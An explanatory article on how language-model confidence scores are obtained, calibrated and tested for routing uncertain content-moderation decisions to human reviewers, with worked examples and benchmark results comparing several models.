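# Language model confidence in content moderation and the routing of uncertain cases to human reviewers

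## What a confidence score is for in content moderation

Content moderation means checking what people post, send or generate on an online service against the service's rules, and acting on violations. Platforms have long split this work between software and human reviewers. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are now taking over much of the reviewers' part. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, language models had replaced about half of all requests for human review by June 2026, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarizes Financial Times reporting. For some types of content, Meta wanted AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks by the end of the year.

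The usual plan is to let the model act when its confidence is high and send the rest to human reviewers. Each decision therefore needs a confidence score, a number that must be lower for the decisions the model gets wrong. Otherwise, reviewers spend their time confirming correct decisions while the model's mistakes take effect without review.

### How an item moves through the pipeline

Suppose someone posts a comment under a news story. The model receives the comment and a written rule, such as a ban on threats against a named person. It produces a decision, either to flag the comment as breaking the rule or not to flag it, and a confidence score. Engineers can get this score in several ways, such as asking the model to write a percentage or reading the probability it gave to the word "flag". A separate program then uses the decision and the score to act on the comment (by deleting it or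 showing it to fewer people), leave it up, or escalate it (by putting it in a queue for a human reviewer).

Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes the same division of labor. One model predicts whether a piece of content is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a review team. This design doesn't depend on the kind of model that makes the prediction, so a language model can replace an older classifier without other changes.

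Platforms can use confidence thresholds both to remove posts and to clear them from the review queue. In 2025 Meta began to require more confidence before removing content, by raising the thresholds of its automated systems and, in some cases, requiring several layers of review, as it reported in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*. The company was also using language models to take items out of the review queue when it was "highly confident" that they broke no rule, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Mistakes in clearing posts are harder to notice than mistakes in removing them. An author can appeal a wrongful removal, but a harmful post cleared from the queue stays up, and the platform learns of it only if somebody reports it or a later check finds it.

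Some cases go to people regardless of the model's confidence score. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) lists legally required reports to law enforcement and final decisions on appeals over disabled accounts among the matters that stay with human staff. People handle these cases because the stakes are high, and would still do so if a model were right 99.9% of the time.

### Why overall accuracy cannot pick the items to send

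A model's decision counts as right if it matches the reference label, which is a human judgment, usually a majority vote among several raters. A false alarm is a harmless item that the model flags, and a miss is a harmful item that it does not flag. Accuracy is the share of decisions that match their reference labels.

Reference labels are not fixed, because raters disagree and labeling practices change. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram at 0.09% to 0.11%, up from 0.06% to 0.07%. The company attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and new review workflows, which changed how reviewers labeled the samples. An unchanged model would get different accuracy scores when tested against labels from before and after such a change.

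Which items get labeled also matters. Meta estimates its precision (the share of enforcement actions that were correct) by having reviewers relabel samples of the content it has acted on. This finds false alarms but cannot find misses, because missed items never enter the sample.

Accuracy also adds the two kinds of error together. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, pooled items from seven public safety datasets, about 1,400 in all and roughly half of them harmful, and put the same flag-or-not question to a range of models. Google's Gemma-2-9B was right on 82.7% of items and OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini on 84.7%, which looks like a near tie. But Gemma-2-9B flagged 27.2% of the harmless items and missed 7.5% of the harmful ones, whereas gpt-4.1-mini flagged 5.7% of the harmless items and missed 24.9% of the harmful ones. Reviewers behind the first model would mostly be rescuing innocent posts; behind the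 second they would mostly be hunting for what it let through. (Both are small or older models, and Hu tested none of the strongest current ones as moderators.)

Overall accuracy is nearly meaningless on a real platform because harmful items are rare. Meta's 2026 report gives a prevalence of 0.15% to 0.16% for violent and graphic content on Facebook. If the higher figure is treated as a share of posts, a million posts contain about 1,600 violations. A program that never flagged anything would be right 99.84% of the time. A model with gpt-4.1-mini's error rates would catch about 1,200 of the violations but also flag some 57,000 harmless posts. Its accuracy would be 94%, and only about one in fifty of its flags would be correct. The false-alarm rate on ordinary posts would probably be lower than in Hu's test, since several of the datasets include harmless items that resemble harmful ones, but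 even a low rate can produce more false flags than correct ones.

The same difficulty affects the figure Meta publishes for its own mistakes. Meta reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. If the total were 200 billion, 0.1% would be 200 million pieces. Because the figure is a percentage of everything posted, readers can't use it to work out what share of removals were wrong.

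Even a good accuracy figure is an average, and an average does not identify individual items. In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's AI moderation struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and wrongly took down posts. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average (Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both statements can be true, because a model can make fewer mistakes than people overall and still make most of them in a few languages or on one kind of joke. A reviewer would want to see the items in those groups.

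An experiment on posts from the social network Bluesky shows how many of a model's errors a usable confidence score can route to reviewers. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested Jev and Laya, two models that read ordinary text but return a fixed choice with a confidence value instead of prose. Each model saw the post, with any image replaced by a description, and five similar posts with the past decisions on them. Jev was right on 86.7% of the 3,689 posts. On the 71.9% of posts where its confidence was at least 0.8, it was right 94.3% of the time. These figures imply that it was right on only about 67% of the remaining 28%, so sending those posts to reviewers would have given them roughly seven in ten of its errors.

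Laya was right on 66.0% of the same posts. Only 19.2% of its decisions reached a confidence of 0.8, and on those it was right 63.4% of the time. A platform that automated only those decisions would have been slightly less accurate than one that chose which posts to automate at random.

### Calibration

One thing to ask of a confidence score is that its numbers mean what they appear to mean. Of all the decisions a model makes at 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. This property is calibration. In symbols, with ŷ for the model's decision, y for the reference label and p̂ for the stated confidence, a model is perfectly calibrated if

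P(ŷ = y | p̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

No finite test can check this at every value of p, so researchers sort decisions into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The standard summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, write it for M bins of equal width as

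ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where N is the number of decisions, |Bₘ| is the number that fall into bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of those that are correct and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence.

If a model makes 100 decisions at a confidence of 0.95 and gets 80 right, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 0.15. If it makes another 100 at 0.60 and gets 55 right, the gap is 0.05. Each bin holds half the decisions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10, which means that confidence differed from accuracy by an average of ten percentage points. The formula uses absolute gaps, so the ECE doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low. In this example, it was too high in both bins.

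Measuring calibration over all items together can hide large differences between harmful and harmless ones. In Hu's test, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.368 over all items, but the error was 0.030 on harmful items, which is nearly perfect, and 0.730 on harmless items. The model flagged 85% of the harmless items, and it flagged almost everything with high confidence, which happened to be justified when the item was harmful.

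### Error ranking

In a reviewer's queue, the wrong decisions should have the lowest scores. Error ranking is how well the scores achieve that ordering, and it is a separate property from calibration. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) recommends treating the two as separate tasks, and concentrates on ranking because calibration already has many effective remedies.

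An invented example with ten decisions shows the difference. The model gets seven right and three wrong, and two scoring methods each assign a confidence score to every decision.

| Item | Reference label | Model's decision | Result | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | flag | right | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 2 | harmless | do not flag | right | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 3 | harmless | do not flag | right | 0.70 | 0.98 |
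| 4 | harmful | flag | right | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 5 | harmless | do not flag | right | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 6 | harmful | flag | right | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 7 | harmless | do not flag | right | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 8 | harmless | flag | false alarm | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 9 | harmful | do not flag | miss | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 10 | harmless | flag | false alarm | 0.70 | 0.91 |

Score A assigns 0.70 to each of ten moderation decisions, seven of which are correct. It is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but it is useless for routing because any threshold either automates all ten decisions or escalates all ten to human reviewers.

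Score B is badly calibrated. Its average is 0.955 against an accuracy of 0.70, so the ECE is 0.255. An operator who read the scores as probabilities and automated everything above 0.90 would automate all three errors. But the score ranks every error below every correct decision, so a threshold between 0.93 and 0.94 would escalate exactly the three errors. The operator needs some labeled examples to find that threshold, because the scores alone don't show where the errors begin.

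Reversing Score B, so that item 10 gets 1.00 and item 1 gets 0.91, does not change the ECE, because all ten values still fall into the top of the ten equal-width bins. But the items the model gets wrong now have the highest scores, so escalating the three lowest-scoring items would send none of the three errors to a reviewer.

Coverage and selective risk describe the effect of moving the threshold. Coverage is the share of items that the system decides automatically, and selective risk is the error rate among those items. With Score B in its original order, selective risk is zero at 70% coverage, 12.5% at 80% (one error in eight), 22% at 90% and 30% at full coverage. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve. The area under that curve (AURC) summarizes it in one number, where lower is better. In a small test, AURC is the average selective risk over every possible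 cutoff, which is about 0.065 for Score B. Reversing Score B's order raises it to 0.63. Score A doesn't rank the items, so they have to be picked at random, which gives an AURC of 0.30 on average.

Score B's AURC is above zero even though its ranking is the best possible, because some errors must be included at high coverage. AURC therefore depends on both how well a score ranks errors and how many errors there are. Geifman and colleagues subtract the lowest AURC possible for a given error rate and call the remainder excess AURC, which is zero for a perfect ranking.

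Real models can differ in the same way as the invented scores. In Hu's test, Qwen2.5-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and OLMo-2-7B, an open model, had almost identical calibration errors (ECE) of 0.126 and 0.127, so ECE alone would not have distinguished them. Their AURCs were 0.048 and 0.246. When Hu kept only the more confident half of each model's decisions, Qwen's error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4%, and OLMo's from 32.2% to 24.7%.

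Some of that gap exists because OLMo makes more errors. Geifman and colleagues' formula for the lowest possible AURC allows a rough correction. The lowest possible AURC is about 0.01 at Qwen's error rate and 0.06 at OLMo's, while a random order would give 0.136 and 0.322. Qwen's confidence therefore achieves about 70% of the possible improvement over a random order, and OLMo's less than 30%. This means Qwen's confidence is also better at ranking its answers, though Hu ran Qwen only once, at mixed numerical precision, and treats the Qwen figures as indicative.

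### Where the idea comes from

Researchers studied classifiers that can decline to answer long before language models existed. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, looked for the rule that lets a machine reading printed characters make the fewest errors at a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the general relation between the two rates. The best rule is to reject an item when the probability of its most likely answer falls below a threshold, which depends on how undesirable a rejection is. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied this idea, by then known as selective prediction, to modern neural networks. Its method takes a trained classifier, a confidence score and a target error rate, and searches labeled examples for a threshold that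 keeps the true error rate below the target with high probability. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, it kept errors under 1% while the network still answered for 78% of the images. The method only needs the score to rank the answers, not to be a true probability. Its guarantee assumes that future items come from the same source as the labeled examples, which is a fair assumption for a fixed set of photographs but a less safe one for what people post online.

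### Users' posts, and chatbot prompts and replies

Content moderation can mean a social platform moderating what its users write to one another, or an AI developer moderating conversations with a chatbot. In the second case, a guard model, which is a language model trained to classify content as safe or unsafe, reads the user's prompt before the chatbot answers, or reads the prompt and reply together before the user sees the reply. If the content is unsafe, the service can refuse the prompt or withhold the reply.

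The same metrics apply to moderating platform posts and chatbot conversations, but the numbers from one may not hold for the other. A platform can leave a doubtful post up or hold it back until a reviewer gets to it, but someone talking to a chatbot expects an answer within seconds, so a human reviewer will usually see the exchange only afterwards. The text also differs. Prompts include jailbreaks, messages written to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, and replies are machine-generated, with patterns that vary by chatbot. When Liu and colleagues tested Llama-Guard, an early guard model from Meta, on replies from ten chatbots, its ECE ranged from 10.5% to 49.4% depending on the chatbot.

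Users' posts pose a particular difficulty because what counts as a violation depends on where the post appears. In one test on Reddit comments, half of which break a rule, a system has to name the community rule that a comment breaks or answer that it breaks none. Answering "none" every time scores 50%. According to published results that Mazzoni and Failla cite, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since superseded, scored 57.7% at its high reasoning setting with the most helpful context. Jev scored 53.6% when given the full list of rules and some past decisions.

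Much of the evidence on confidence comes from moderating chatbot conversations. Liu and colleagues examined guard models built for prompts and replies. Four of the seven datasets in Hu's test (BeaverTails, XSTest, WildGuard and Aegis) consist of chatbot prompts, either alone or with replies. ToxiGen, one of the datasets closest to ordinary posts, consists of machine-written statements about social groups.

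## Getting a confidence score from a language model

Engineers get a confidence score for a moderation decision in three main ways. They can read the probability the model assigned to the word or letter that states its decision (token probability), ask the model to state its confidence as a number (verbalized confidence), or ask the same question several times and count how often the decision is the same (sampling agreement). These methods can give quite different scores for the same post. They also require different kinds of access to the model, and several current commercial models no longer return token probabilities.

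### Token probability

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. If the prompt allows only a one-token answer, such as "A" for flag or "B" for do not flag, the probabilities of those tokens at that step are the model's probabilities for the two decisions.

Model services usually return natural logarithms of these probabilities, known as log-probabilities. Suppose "A" has a log-probability of -0.05 and "B" has -3.1. Raising e to those powers gives 0.951 and 0.045. The sum is 0.996, because the model gave the remaining 0.4% to other tokens. Dividing by the sum, a step known as renormalizing, makes the two options add up to one:

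P(flag) = 0.951 / (0.951 + 0.045) = 0.955

The confidence score is the larger of the two renormalized probabilities, so in a two-way decision it never falls below 0.5.

For general-purpose models, Hu read the token probabilities of the options "(A)" and "(B)" immediately after a fixed opening to the answer. For guard models, Hu used the probabilities of the two words each model normally answers with, such as "safe" and "unsafe".

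Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, allowed four answers: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 for inconclusive evidence and 3 for a rule whose definition doesn't settle the case. Their program requested the 20 most probable tokens and kept those that stood for a valid answer. It then added up the probabilities of tokens that stood for the same answer, since a vocabulary may hold "1" with and without a leading space as separate tokens, and rescaled the totals to sum to 1.

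Renormalizing can hide how much probability the model gave to tokens other than the labels. If a model gives 0.60 to "A", 0.03 to "B" and the rest to tokens that would begin a refusal or a comment, the renormalized confidence in "A" is still 0.95. An operator can catch such cases by also recording the labels' total probability before renormalizing, which is 0.63 here, and escalating items where it is low.

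Some systems use entropy instead of the largest probability. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

In a two-way decision, entropy is 1 bit when both options have a probability of 0.5, and it falls steadily to zero as the larger probability approaches 1. (It is about 0.27 bits in the example above.) Entropy therefore falls whenever confidence rises, so both scores rank the items in the same order from most to least certain. Hu left entropy out of the comparison of signals for this reason.

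With four possible answers, entropy and top probability can rank posts differently. If post A has probabilities of 0.55, 0.45, 0 and 0, and post B has 0.60, 0.14, 0.13 and 0.13, then B has the higher top probability but also the higher entropy (1.60 bits against 0.99). Bachar and colleagues turn entropy into a confidence score by dividing it by its maximum (2 bits for four answers) and subtracting the result from 1, which gives 0.50 for A and 0.20 for B. A system that escalates the least confident post first would therefore start with B if it used entropy and with A if it used top probability.

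### Verbalized confidence

One method is to ask the model, in the prompt, for a confidence score along with its decision. Hu asked for a whole number from 1 to 10 and rescaled it to a range of 0 to 1. Bachar and colleagues asked for a percentage, which they rounded to the nearest multiple of five, and for one of five bands from "very low" to "very high". Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had models write a percentage directly after each label, so "OL90" meant offensive language at 90% confidence.

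The model generates this figure as text, like the rest of its answer. The figure need not match the token probability, so a model can write "90" after a decision to which it gave a probability of 0.6. The figure is also coarse, since a scale from 1 to 10 gives thousands of posts at most ten different values.

Language models sometimes fail to give a confidence score. Reiter and colleagues got a usable score for 98.1% of labels, and one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, accounted for nearly three quarters of the missing ones. A moderation system needs a rule for items without a score, and the safest is to send them to a human reviewer.

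Well before these moderation tests, Kadavath and colleagues studied whether models can judge their own answers (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, 2022), and Tian and colleagues looked for ways to get calibrated confidence scores from models fine-tuned with human feedback (*Just Ask for Calibration*, 2023). Bachar and colleagues conclude from studies including Xiong and colleagues' *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024) that written confidence is poorly calibrated and depends heavily on the prompt and the model. They also cite a 2025 comparison by Ni and colleagues, which found that token probabilities are more accurate than written confidence but, unlike it, need a tuned threshold.

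Hu's results only partly agree with this. In all six open general-purpose models, the confidence score the model wrote was better calibrated than the token probability, but the token probability ranked the errors better.

### Sampling agreement

An operator can also send the same prompt several times and use the share of answers that give the most common decision as the confidence score. This requires some randomness in how the model picks its tokens, which a setting called temperature controls. Without randomness, the model picks the most probable token every time, so repeating the prompt gives almost no new information.

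Five answers to a flag-or-not question can split only 3–2, 4–1 or 5–0, so the score is 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0. If 85% of posts get five identical answers, an operator whose reviewers can handle 25% of posts has to escalate the 15% with a split vote and pick the other 10% at random from the unanimous posts. The number of possible scores grows slowly with more answers, and 21 answers allow only 11.

Chance also affects the score. If the model answers directly, without reasoning first, and the temperature is set to 1, each answer is a random draw from its token probabilities. A post with a flag probability of 0.95 then gets five identical answers about 77% of the time, and a post with a flag probability of 0.70 gets them about 17% of the time. In either case, five identical answers produce a score of 1.0. For direct answers, sampling is therefore an expensive and noisy way to estimate a probability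 that some services return in a single call.

High sampling agreement also shows only that the model gives the same answer repeatedly. Reiter and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The median kappa was 0.91 between repeated runs of the same model with the same prompt, but 0.54 between the models' labels and the human majority label. The models therefore consistently gave many labels that differed from the human majority label, and sampling agreement would assign those labels high confidence.

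Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in *Semantic uncertainty* (2023), extends sampling to free text. It groups sampled answers that mean the same thing and computes entropy over the groups, so that two wordings of one answer don't count as disagreement. Moderation decisions chosen from a fixed list don't need this grouping, because each label is already a group. Grouping could still help with written explanations, for instance by finding posts that a model flags every time but for different reasons.

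### What each signal costs

The table gives a rough comparison of costs, based on what Reiter and colleagues paid for GPT-5.4 and scaled to 1,000 posts. Their instructions took 517 tokens, the average tweet 19, and the label two, so nearly all of the cost came from sending the prompt. The comparison assumes that the provider doesn't charge for log-probabilities and that each sampled answer needs its own request.

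| Signal | What the model service must return | Possible scores in a two-way decision | Cost per 1,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Log-probabilities for the answer | Almost any value from 0.5 to 1 | $1.37 |
| Verbalized confidence | Text | As many as the scale has, often 10 to 21 | $1.56 |
| Sampling agreement, five answers | Text, with some randomness | Three | $6.85 |

With GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, the same three costs are about 8, 9 and 41 cents. Even at those prices, the difference would matter to a platform that checks a billion posts a day.

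### Which models return token probabilities

Token probability is fine-grained and takes little extra computation, but developers of commercial models increasingly withhold it. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from their requests unless the model's reasoning (the working it writes out before its answer) is switched off. Reasoning can be switched off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so those two don't offer token probabilities. The same rule applies to the temperature setting, so anyone using sampling agreement with GPT-6 Astra has to accept the level of randomness OpenAI has chosen.

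Access to log-probabilities can also be patchy when reasoning is off. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers who tested several earlier models found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token, but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. One developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4. For a two-way decision, the chosen token's log-probability is nearly enough. In the worked example, its probability was 0.951, compared with 0.955 after renormalizing, which can only raise the figure. The four-answer entropy score also needs the log-probabilities of the alternatives.

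Another developer wanted to use log-probabilities as a confidence signal for classification labels, but reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that the API returned an empty list of them when the request enforced a fixed answer format. This makes log-probabilities harder to use in moderation, where a program has to parse every answer.

Providers can withdraw access to log-probabilities, as Google did with its Gemini 3 models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Google's cloud platform in July 2025. Developers later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests to Gemini 3 models had suddenly begun to fail. J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, whether this was a bug. The reply was that it was working as intended and that the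 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. A platform that used these log-probabilities to build its review queue would have lost its confidence score when the requests began to fail.

Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that lets software written for OpenAI's models call its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores requests for token log-probabilities and returns only one answer per request. It ignores most unsupported settings without an error message, so a moderation program moved from OpenAI would keep running but receive no log-probabilities.

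Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, avoid this dependence because the operator's own software computes the probabilities. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, built for moderation, come in two sizes, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. They read a policy that the developer supplies and reason about whether the content breaks it (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). An operator who hosts one can read the token probabilities of the verdict, but only after the model has finished reasoning, and that reasoning changes what the probabilities measure. OpenAI warns in its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that the model can take a lot of time and computing power.

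### When the model reasons before its verdict

If a model has written three paragraphs concluding that a post is a threat, the next token is almost certain to be "flag". The probability of that token reflects how clearly the verdict follows from the reasoning. It contains little information about whether the reasoning was right, or whether a second attempt would have reached a different verdict.

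In symbols, with r for one possible reasoning text,

P(flag | post) = Σᵣ P(r | post) × P(flag | post, r)

When a model reasons before answering, a single run gives only the probability of the label given the reasoning it happened to write. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to "flag" in 70% of runs and "do not flag" in 30%, and the model then gives its conclusion a probability of 0.99 either way. Each run shows a confidence of 0.99, but the probability of "flag" over all runs is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70. An operator can estimate this by sampling several runs and averaging their probabilities for "flag", but each run requires generating the reasoning again.

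The two moderation studies that examined reasoning appear to disagree. Bachar and colleagues found that reasoning inflated confidence and harmed calibration, but they gave no figures and left the scores based on reasoning out of their results. In Hu's test, a model trained to reason was better calibrated than the model it was made from, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.109 against 0.368.

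Bachar and colleagues prompted the same models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, either to answer directly or to write exactly three reasoning steps first. Hu compared Llama-3.1-8B, which answered directly, with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version that DeepSeek had trained further on reasoning examples. Hu's comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of reasoning before the verdict from the effect of the extra training.

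The models in the two studies also started at different levels of accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B was right on only 53.6% of Hu's items, little better than a coin toss, while the reasoning version was right on 81.5%. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which would be about 0.90 for the original model and 0.92 for the reasoning version. On that assumption, confidence didn't fall, and calibration improved because the model was right more often. The models in Bachar and colleagues' video test started out right in roughly 80% to 90% of cases, so their accuracy had less room to rise to match any increase in confidence.

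The results are therefore compatible, because reasoning may raise confidence in both settings but improve calibration only if accuracy rises by more than confidence does. Running one open-weight model on the same items with reasoning on and off would test this directly. Neither study included the strongest current models, and outside researchers couldn't run the token-probability version of the test on GPT-6 Astra. Hu already had this problem with OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, for which only the verdict and the written score were available.

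### How the prompt changes the figure

Operators often change a prompt for reasons unrelated to confidence, such as saving money. To test the effects of such changes, Reiter and colleagues had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 setups, run three times each. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4, three Llama models and two Mistral models. The setups varied whether the tweets came singly or in batches of six, whether the prompt asked for a confidence figure, and whether it asked about offensive language and hate speech separately or together and, if together, in which order.

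Giving the models posts in batches instead of one at a time cut the cost by about 76%. It also lowered the average confidence in offensive-language labels by 6.6 percentage points, and confidence fell in all seven models. If a platform set its threshold at 90% using single posts and then switched to batches, it would probably escalate many more posts, even with the same posts and model.

A threshold doesn't carry over between models either. Average confidence in hate-speech labels ran from 66.4% for Llama 3.1 8B to 94.4% for GPT-5.4.

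Asking for a confidence figure changed the labels. It raised the share of tweets labeled offensive by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share labeled hate speech by 1.0 point on average. The average decline in hate-speech labels came from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose share fell by 12.3 points. Changes in the other six models ranged from −1.5 to +2.7 points, with a slight increase on average. An operator who measures error rates without the confidence question and adds it later is therefore running a somewhat different classifier from the one measured.

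The order of the answer options can matter even more. Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" in tests of four models on three datasets. In four of the twelve model-dataset combinations, the swap reversed whether the model mainly raised false alarms or mainly missed harmful items. The most extreme case was OLMo-2-7B on a set of moral judgments, where the false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73% and the miss rate fell from 80% to 2%. Hu reported the effect on decisions, not on confidence, but a flipped decision means that the probability of "flag" crossed 0.5. The token probabilities in these small models evidently reflect, in part, a bias toward one letter. An operator can reduce this effect by asking each question with both letter orders and averaging the two flag probabilities, which doubles the number of model calls.

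Rewording the instructions reversed the main type of error in only one of the twelve combinations, but it could still change the error rates substantially. On XSTest, a set that includes harmless prompts resembling harmful ones, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 97% of the harmless prompts under the original wording and 49% under a paraphrase. It is less clear how much a paraphrase changes the written confidence figure, because Reiter and colleagues kept their wording fixed. Operators don't need to know this if they settle the prompt before choosing a threshold and choose the threshold again whenever the prompt changes.

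## Testing whether the score predicts wrong decisions

An operator can test whether a confidence score is useful for routing by running the model on items that people have already labeled and checking whether the wrong decisions have the lowest scores. Hu's Safety-Flag study is the fullest published test of this kind for moderation. It uses small or older models, but its design would work equally well with a current model and a platform's own posts.

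### How Hu set up the test

Hu drew 198 to 200 items from each of seven public datasets and converted the datasets' different labels to either "flag" or "don't flag."

| Dataset | What the model judges | What counts as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | A prompt and a chatbot's reply | Any of 14 kinds of harm |
| XSTest | A prompt | An unsafe prompt, as opposed to a harmless one that resembles it |
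| Ethics | A described action | An immoral action |
| WildGuard | A prompt, sometimes a jailbreak | A harmful prompt |
| Aegis | A prompt or an exchange | An unsafe exchange |
| ToxiChat | A message or dialogue | Toxic content |
| ToxiGen | A statement about a social group | A toxicity rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 |

About half the items in each dataset are harmful. If all of them were, a model that flagged everything would be right every time, and the test couldn't measure how often it flags harmless content.

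Six general-purpose models judged the same items under the same instruction: Qwen2.5 (7 and 32 billion parameters), Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Only two of their 8,388 answers were unreadable. Hu also ran four guard models in their own formats and three reference models: gpt-4.1-mini, gpt-5.4-mini and the reasoning version of Llama.

Bad reference labels would distort this test, because a sensible decision made with high confidence would count as a confident error. Hu therefore had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items, 25 from each dataset except ToxiGen. Their agreement with the reference labels, measured by kappa, was 0.89 and 0.87. Agreement was lower on Aegis, where kappa was 0.68 and 0.61 with the labels but 0.91 between the two models. Twenty-five items is a small sample, but some of the errors counted on Aegis are probably due to disputable labels.

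Hu left out ToxiGen statements with a toxicity rating of 3, the middle of the scale, which gives cleaner labels but an easier test. Many posts in a platform's review queue would be in that middle range.

A small test can show which kind of error a model mostly makes. When Hu repeatedly drew 100 items per dataset, the main type of error never changed for any of the five ranked models, which exclude Qwen2.5-32B. The ranking by expected calibration error (ECE) was less stable. Removing only the Aegis dataset changed the order of the models, and the new order had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the original.

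### False alarms, misses and calibration

| Model | Correct | False alarms | Misses | ECE, all items | ECE, harmful | ECE, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 | 0.080 | 0.172 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 0.073 | 0.264 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 | 0.250 | 0.139 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 | 0.085 | 0.322 |
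| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 0.310 | 0.063 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 0.030 | 0.730 |

Llama flagged every harmless action in the Ethics set, while OLMo missed more than half of the harmful items. Llama and Mistral also flagged a ToxiGen statement about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents. OLMo let through a slur-free statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools.

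These tendencies vary with the content. OLMo missed 94% of the harmful exchanges in BeaverTails but only 16% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. They also depend on the prompt. When Hu swapped the answer letters, only OLMo and Gemma switched their main type of error, but Llama's false alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%.

A moderation model lets through nearly all the posts on a platform, so OLMo's misses would be much harder to find than Llama's false alarms.

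OLMo has the highest miss rate in the table but almost the lowest ECE. This is possible because ECE compares confidence with accuracy, and a model that is often wrong can score well if its confidence is low enough. OLMo was right on about 46% of the harmful items and 90% of the harmless ones. Its ECE on each group suggests that its average confidence was about 77% on harmful items, which is 31 points too high, and about 84% on harmless items, which is 6 points too low. ECE groups decisions by confidence and ignores the reference label, so the two gaps partly cancel:

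(0.310 − 0.063) / 2 ≈ 0.12

This is close to the 0.127 that Hu measured over all items. An operator who saw only the overall figure would not know that OLMo's confidence was far too high on the items that matter most.

The other models were much more confident than OLMo. Averaged over the six, confidence was 94% and accuracy 74%, according to Hu. A model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its ECE, which comes to 99.5% for Gemma and 99% for each Qwen model. The true averages must be close to these limits, since the limits for the six models themselves average 94%. With Gemma, a threshold of 0.95 would therefore automate at least nine in ten decisions. The useful differences in its confidence are mostly very close to 1, for example between 0.99 and 0.9999. (Temperature scaling, a correction covered in the next section, spreads such values out without changing their order.)

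A model's calibration also changes when harmful posts are rarer than in a balanced test. If nearly all posts are harmless, its ECE moves toward the figure in the table's last column. Gemma's would rise from 0.168 to about 0.26 and Llama's from 0.368 to about 0.73, while OLMo's would fall to about 0.06. These estimates assume the platform's harmless posts resemble those in the test.

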